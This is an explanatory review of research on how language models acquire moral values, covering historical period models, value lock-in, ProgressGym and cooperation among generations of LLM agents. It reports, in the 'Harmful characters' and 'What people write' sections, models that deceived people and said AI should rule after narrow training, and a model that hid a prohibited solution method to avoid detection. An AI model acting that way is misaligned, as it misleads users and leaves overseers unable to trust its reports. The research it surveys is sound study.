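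The method starts by giving a few claims random labels. It then labels other claims and reconsiders earlier labels, using the model to check how well each label can be predicted from the others. It mostly keeps changes that make the whole set more predictable, and it removes contradictions, such as labeling both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" as true. The model gets no information about which labels are right. If it has absorbed a coherent idea of politeness, the labels should gradually reflect that idea.

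The researchers then compared the labels with those of human raters. On a sample of everyday moral claims, all four models reached at least 81 per cent agreement, although the smaller of two Llama models had done little better than chance when asked directly. On another set of everyday cases, the model Mistral improved from 67 to 96 per cent. It improved only from 49 to 60 per cent at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

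These results show that base models already contain a good deal of ordinary moral judgement, in a form consistent enough to recover, but not that the models would act on it. "Correct" here means agreeing with particular people. The raters for one of the two benchmarks were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and some of its cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models trained on recent web text may have seen those discussions, and perhaps the benchmark itself. Coherent moral views also aren't necessarily decent, since a code of caste can be coherent. The method might recover slaveholders' views just as well from a model trained on their writings.

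### Historical language models as a check

Historical language models can help separate older norms from the influence of chatbots, because their training text predates chatbots. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Talkie, the 1930 model that Yakura and colleagues used in their experiment on the illusion of moral decline, has 13 billion parameters, nearly as many as the largest Qwen3 model in the test. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three much smaller models on Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, the largest with 349 million parameters. When Kocur prompted that model for the year the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

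So far researchers have tested these models' language and knowledge much more thoroughly than their morals. Luo and colleagues measured reasoning, the ability to follow instructions, and knowledge of 1,744 historical events. They warn that their tests would not detect social values that had leaked in from text written after 1913. Facts about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 did leak in, because library records may date a journal by its first issue and so let much later volumes through. If the model's answers reflected a surprisingly modern view of race, nobody could be sure that the view came from text written by 1913.

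Post-training can also bring in modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues point out that developers often use current AI systems to train period models to hold a conversation, which introduces modern habits of language and behaviour. They tried to avoid this by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical sources. Talkie's developers, by contrast, used feedback from modern AI, so some of its conversational behaviour may be modern.

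Yakura and colleagues collected some direct evidence about Talkie's moral views. They asked it twelve contested questions adapted from opinion polls, the oldest from 1936. They sampled its answers repeatedly and chose one per question, favouring its most frequent position but also requiring that participants could plausibly guess the answer. The answers suited their experiment, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to survey the model's values. The open conversations afterwards are more informative. Participants asked Talkie about women, race, homosexuality and immigration, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups differently.

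Comparisons of human societies have found a similar inconsistency, with wide agreement on basic values but much less on whom those values cover. A model can absorb from its training text both a strong norm of fairness and the limits on whom that norm covers.

Kocur's models reproduce the antisemitism of their period. Prompted with a phrase from the time meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model instead imitated a sober statistical article and made up contradictory figures for the Jewish population. Because the prompt named the topic, these examples show only that such writing is easy to elicit.

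To test the largest model without such a prompt, Kocur had it continue 2,577 neutral passages. About 12 per cent of the continuations (320) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest were similar, about 1 per cent of all continuations would contain prejudice, though a sample of 32 leaves a wide margin of error. Five modern language models rated an earlier version of this set, but their estimates of the prejudiced share, from 6 to 40 per cent, varied too much to resolve the uncertainty.

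None of these projects reports a test like the one on Qwen3. Researchers could run one by giving period models requests that someone in 1900 might have received. For example, a clerk might be asked to forge a reference or to write an honest one, so that refusing would not always be the right answer. Kocur's models come in three sizes, so testing them would give an early indication of whether any prosocial leaning grows with model size. Talkie also has a modern counterpart with the same design and training budget, but trained on recent web text. Comparing the two would help to separate the effect of the text from that of the design. If larger period models leaned towards honesty without any help from chatbots, Law's case would be much stronger.

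### Harmful characters

Research on post-training casts doubt on the simplest form of the optimistic argument, which assumes that malice is scattered across the human record rather than connected, as decency is. In 2025, researchers trained chatbots on a narrow kind of harm, such as writing code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, some of the models then gave dangerous advice, deceived people and said that AI should rule over humans. This broader effect largely disappeared when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the flawed code, such as a class on computer security.

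A likely explanation is that the training made the models continue text as the kind of character who would do such things. Novels, histories and crime reports often show deceit, cruelty and a love of power in the same person, so a model can learn them together. Later research supported this explanation by finding internal patterns linked both to the bad behaviour and to the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Harmful traits are evidently connected in models, so strengthening one can strengthen others.

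Good traits may be connected in the same way, and developers rely on this when they train an assistant to have a decent character. But post-training does not erase the alternatives to that character. Law cites a 2024 analysis in which models tended to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when later training removed or contradicted what they had learned in post-training.

What people have written about AI also seems to affect the values models absorb. In experiments published in 2026, models behaved worse when more of their pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly, and better when more of it described them behaving well. Some of the difference remained after post-training. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* had already proposed using this effect deliberately, by adding roughly a trillion tokens of invented text in which people are as self-interested as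 real ones but AI systems want only what is good for people.

If a language model behaves like the AI systems described in its training text, some of its values come from quite recent writing. People have told stories about hospitality for thousands of years, but most writing about artificial intelligence is less than a century old, and much of the fiction is about machines that turn on their makers. Such a model may draw more on those stories than on the older ones about hospitality.

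### What people write and what they do

A model learns from what people wrote down and others kept, which is a poor sample of how people behaved. Nearly 98 per cent of the 1913 model's text came from Harvard's library, and 0.07 per cent came from transcripts of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where many ordinary people gave evidence. Almost four fifths of the Polish models' text came from one library in Kraków, and most of the documents were issues of newspapers and other periodicals. Kocur also had to leave out the National Library's collection, the best source for the press of the period, because its server was rejecting requests for the text.

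Yakura and colleagues note that such collections favour people who could write, publish and get institutions to preserve their work. For example, colonial Virginia's lawmakers left a full set of statutes on slavery, while the people they enslaved left very little writing. A model trained on the surviving text would learn far more about how owners justified slavery than about what enslaved people thought of it.

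Even people who left plenty of writing often condemned in print what they or their neighbours did. British law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and clergymen preached against duelling, but gentlemen kept duelling into the nineteenth century. In Chaudhuri's experiment, players who gave fewer than half of their tokens in the last round advised their successors to give about nine out of ten. A model trained only on the sermons or the advice would overestimate how well people behaved.

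Political speech has the same problem. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) includes a 1912 speech by a member of Parliament who opposed giving Irish women the vote for the time being. He argued that too few of them wanted it, but promised not to deny it once they asked. Human readers thought his supportive words were meant to appease people and classed the speech as opposed to women's suffrage. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classed it as both for and against.

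Alizadeh and colleagues found signs of the gap between ideals and practice in language models. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as an error, and by this measure the base models were wrong 12 per cent of the time. The models made fewer errors when the statement said that people "should have" the right, and the researchers suggest that models have learned people's aspirations to overcome bias. But governments deny many of these rights to some of the groups, so some answers counted as errors may accurately describe how people are treated.

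Text can also make people look worse than they are. Newspapers report the shopkeeper who cheats and ignore the hundred who give correct change, and novelists need characters who do wrong. So assuming that people behave a little worse than they write is not enough to correct for the difference between text and conduct.

If models mostly learned the standards people profess, they might behave better than the people who wrote the text. But novels, court reports and diaries also show people professing one standard and following another, and a model can learn that pattern too. Law gives an example from tests of Mythos, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. In rare cases it reached an answer by a prohibited method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

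## Should AI learn present values or how values change?

AI systems can learn from what people write, as language models do, or from how people behave. Either way, they learn values as they stood when the data was collected. If people's values keep improving, these systems will fall behind, so some researchers want AI to learn how values change as well as what they are now.

### Learning from behaviour

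In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns points to situations, and the system learns to earn the most points. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to test whether an AI agent could learn a group's level of altruism by observing its members.

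The researchers recruited 300 US residents, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, to play a timed cooking game. Each player earned points by delivering onion soup. A computer-controlled chef in the other half of the kitchen had to walk further for onions and kept calling for help. Players could leave an onion for this chef on a small bridge, but doing so took time away from their own soup. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players shared 0.14. Players within each group differed from one another by much more than the gap between these averages.

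The researchers then trained an agent on each group's play, using a method that assumes people choose more rewarding actions more often, but not always. In a simplified version with two options, the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on the difference between their rewards. If a group shares one onion in five and cooks the rest, the odds of sharing are one to four, so the reward for sharing must be 1.39 lower than the reward for cooking (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4). For a group that shares one in ten, it must be 2.20 lower. An agent with the first group's rewards will therefore share more often.

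The agent trained on Latino players placed a higher value on sharing, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. It also gave more in a different task, where it could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. But the researchers had specified by hand that onions and money were both "resources", so the agent did not discover the connection itself. They also haven't tested whether the two groups of people differ in the donation task as their agents do. One of the researchers, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, calls the work a "proof of concept" in Joseph (2025), *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

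What the agents learned also depended on when the researchers took their data. In the second round, players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them had a partner who shared onions. These players shared more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. The agents learned only from the first round. Training them on the third-round play of people who had been helped would probably have made them more generous, although each round lasted just one minute.

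*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that such an AI could keep observing people and adapt as their moral values change. Its values would stay up to date, but they would change in whatever direction people's did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns from a community can also learn its prejudices.

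### How a snapshot could hold people back

If values accumulate, an AI that learns only present values stops partway through the process. An assistant trained on the opinions of colonial Virginia's planters, for example, would have gone on defending slavery after many people had turned against it. If values only drift, an AI that follows the trend continues the drift, and learning present values might be safer. A change in values doesn't by itself show whether they are accumulating or drifting.

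An outdated AI could also slow change in people's own values. Researchers call it "value lock-in" when one set of values becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives die out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how personal AI assistants might contribute to lock-in.

In the model, V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would serve her best under current conditions. At each step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. Her values move a fraction w of the way towards E as she learns from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards M through the assistant's influence. The full model also includes random changes and the influence of friends.

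Suppose we leave those two out and let the best values change at a steady speed v. Everything eventually moves at that speed, and the equations imply that the person trails behind by

E − V = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

If v is 1 and w is 0.1, a person whose assistant has no influence trails by 10. If the assistant's influence, α, is 0.2 and the rate at which it updates its estimate, λ, is 0.1, she trails by 30. Raising λ to 0.4 shrinks the gap to 15. An influential assistant therefore does the most harm when it is slow to update its estimate after its user changes.

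People in the model may not notice this, because they use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that fixed-strength alignment risks locking values in, and that more adaptive alignment may work better.

However, E describes the values that work, and these need not be right. During the slave trade, for example, mistrust was useful in parts of Africa. An assistant that kept people trusting their neighbours would have held them back in the model's terms, though many would think it had preserved something good. Tomašev and his co-authors say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims.

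### Learning the direction of change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, propose that AI should learn how moral progress happens. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to make 18 historical models, a smaller and a larger one for each century. These models stand in for the people of their time. Researchers can test an alignment method by letting it learn from one century after another in three tasks:

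- In PG-Follow, the AI has to match each century's values as they change.
- In PG-Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries as well.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI's output also goes into training the model that stands in for people, so each influences the other. The score depends on how close the simulated people come to the values of later centuries.

To score the tasks, the researchers compared models' values, using 5,104 questions to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers. They tried "lifelong" methods, which realign the AI each century with that century's preferences, and "extrapolative" methods, which estimate future preferences from past changes and align the AI with those. For instance, if approval of a practice had risen from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent over three centuries, a straight-line forecast would give 50 per cent for the next.

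The table shows scores for versions built on the previous century's AI and trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, but scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Simple extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| More elaborate extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

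The AI that only kept up with the present did best at PG-Predict, even though that task was meant to reward foresight. With another training technique, the more elaborate extrapolation beat the lifelong methods at both following and predicting, but its scores were still below the lifelong scores in the table. *ProgressGym* describes these results as exploratory, and they give little reason to think that forecasting values is better than keeping up with current ones.

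The historical models may be part of the problem. The 1913 and 1930 models learned only from old text, but *ProgressGym* started with Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on each century's writing. Modern values could easily remain after that training, and *ProgressGym* acknowledges that its models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The historical text is also nearly all in English, and by the paper's counts more than two thirds of it comes from a collection of legal documents.

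A larger difficulty is that *ProgressGym* measures progress by similarity to later centuries, to avoid deciding which values are better. An AI that learned from the fifteenth century could therefore earn credit for anticipating the witch trials of the sixteenth. The tasks can test whether a method predicts change, but someone still has to judge whether the change is an improvement.

### People and AI entrenching each other's beliefs

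Qiu, who was also first author on *ProgressGym*, later studied how lock-in could arise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate some quantity. Each person makes her own observations and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. She then tells the AI her more confident belief.

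Whether this feedback grows or fades depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's report. Each time old opinions pass from the people to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by n × λ₁ × λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, this factor is 0.25, so old opinions fade and new observations lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes certain of a false answer.

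People may trust an AI less than the model assumes if they know that it reflects the views of many people, which would make lock-in less likely. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer and a steady supply of evidence about it. That fits a factual belief, such as whether a harsh punishment deters crime, better than a judgement about whether the punishment is cruel.

To look for signs of such a loop in real use, Qiu, He and their colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They mainly measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures suggested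 a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence of lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges that something else may have changed at the same time as the updates, and people who write about the same subjects can still disagree about them. But if the loop exists, it also makes the direction of moral change harder to learn. Recent shifts in human opinion would partly reflect the influence of earlier AI systems, and a new system could learn that influence as if it were a trend in human values.

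### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an alternative to both present values and historical trends. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. A man who wants revenge on a neighbour, for example, would presumably stop wanting it if he knew the neighbour was innocent. The AI would make this prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the desires that converge.

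An online essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, objects that nobody knows whether this process would converge or whether it has only one possible end point. History isn't reassuring, since countries have moved further apart on subjects such as divorce and obedience. Yudkowsky could reply that people in those countries did not become wiser in the way he imagines, but in that case history doesn't test his proposal.

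The essay proposes that AI systems look for human values in evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by the conditions in which our ancestors evolved. It defines human values as the preferences people evolved to have, including a liking for flowers and mild weather and a sense of fairness. These preferences rank only some outcomes. They firmly rule out killing everyone, but they allow societies to balance individual rights against group cohesion in different ways. According to the essay, the field is far from a complete account of human values but is a starting point for AI researchers.

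Under this proposal, culturally accumulated norms would matter much less than the intuitions people are born with. A commenter on the essay objects that evolved morality favours "my tribe" and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. The author replies that with eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. The reply may be right, but it relies on reasoning about the modern world rather than on evolved preferences alone.

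The essay makes a similar concession about sugar, which people evolved to love but now makes many of them ill. The author says that when evolved values become harmful, an AI may have to ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Another commenter therefore sees the proposal as a continuation of Yudkowsky's, and the author largely agrees. Evolutionary psychology might give an AI a starting point for extrapolating people's values, but it wouldn't determine how far to extrapolate them.

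### Generations of AI agents

If AI agents come to interact mostly with one another, they may develop their own norms. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation would build up among language models over several generations.

In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, 12 agents running on the same model played 12 rounds of a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so the recipient could not return the favour. The donor could see how its partner had treated someone else in the previous round, and a little of what had happened before that. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five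 times with each of three models.

Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose across generations on average, but it failed to develop in two of the five runs. First-generation agents in those two runs gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made some gains in cooperation that later collapsed, and cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined slightly in every run.

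The strategies also became more elaborate, though as with human norms, some of the elaboration brought no improvement. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 per cent in the first round and then respond to what others had given. A tenth-generation agent started at 62 per cent and followed a long formula with penalties for stinginess and a bonus in the final rounds. That bonus could never take effect because the agents could not know which rounds would be the last.

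In another version, agents could spend resources to take resources away from their partners. Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer than without this option. Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. The option to punish also had mixed effects among students in different cities.

All three models date from 2024. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but in a different experiment based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in simulated populations of 12. Successful types spread until only one remained. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type was most often the one left in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

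Cooperation was much less secure when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. The aggressive type then won between 52 and 77 per cent of the time. Because the strategies never changed, the experiment can show which existing strategies spread, but not whether later generations improve on earlier ones. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse under cultural evolution.

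Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, designed a setting closer to the Alanya fishery. Their agents harvest from a shared stock that grows back, without being told exactly how their actions affect their earnings. They can punish one another, learn from the more successful, and propose and vote on a rule that everyone sees in the next round. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. But newcomers never replace the agents, so the rules don't have to survive a change of generation.

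### Selection or rewriting?

The rise in cooperation among Claude agents may not mean that selection favoured generous strategies, because new agents rewrote the strategies they inherited. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

A bias of this kind can outweigh selection. Suppose 12 agents give an average of 50 per cent, and the six richest, who survive, give an average of 48 per cent. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write versions that give 56 per cent. The next generation then averages 52 per cent, so generosity has risen even though selection worked against it. The version of Price's equation used for the two villages leaves out this effect because it applies only when learners copy norms faithfully.

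Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues designed *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026) to separate the two effects. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. Agents paid a fine for each wrong answer in one market and a fee for every token they produced in another. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions.

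A third condition had no payments and no bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Any consistent change in this group would have to come from the rewriting, because success did not affect which instructions survived. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
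|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market, and to 67 per cent in the third condition, which had no selection. Rewriting may therefore account for about half of the gain, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance as the cause of the rise without selection. Accuracy was significantly higher in the first market than without selection, but token use was not.

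Wrong answers carried no penalty in the second market, and accuracy collapsed. Agents that wrote less saved money but made more mistakes because they skipped intermediate steps. Selection for one trait can therefore also increase an unwanted one, as in the model where generosity within groups evolved together with hostility towards outsiders.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure cooperation, but researchers could use the same control in the donation game by choosing the six survivors at random and checking whether Claude agents still became more generous. If the agents did, the model would be adding generosity each time it rewrote a strategy, much as people retelling a warning about purple berries turned it into a prohibition.
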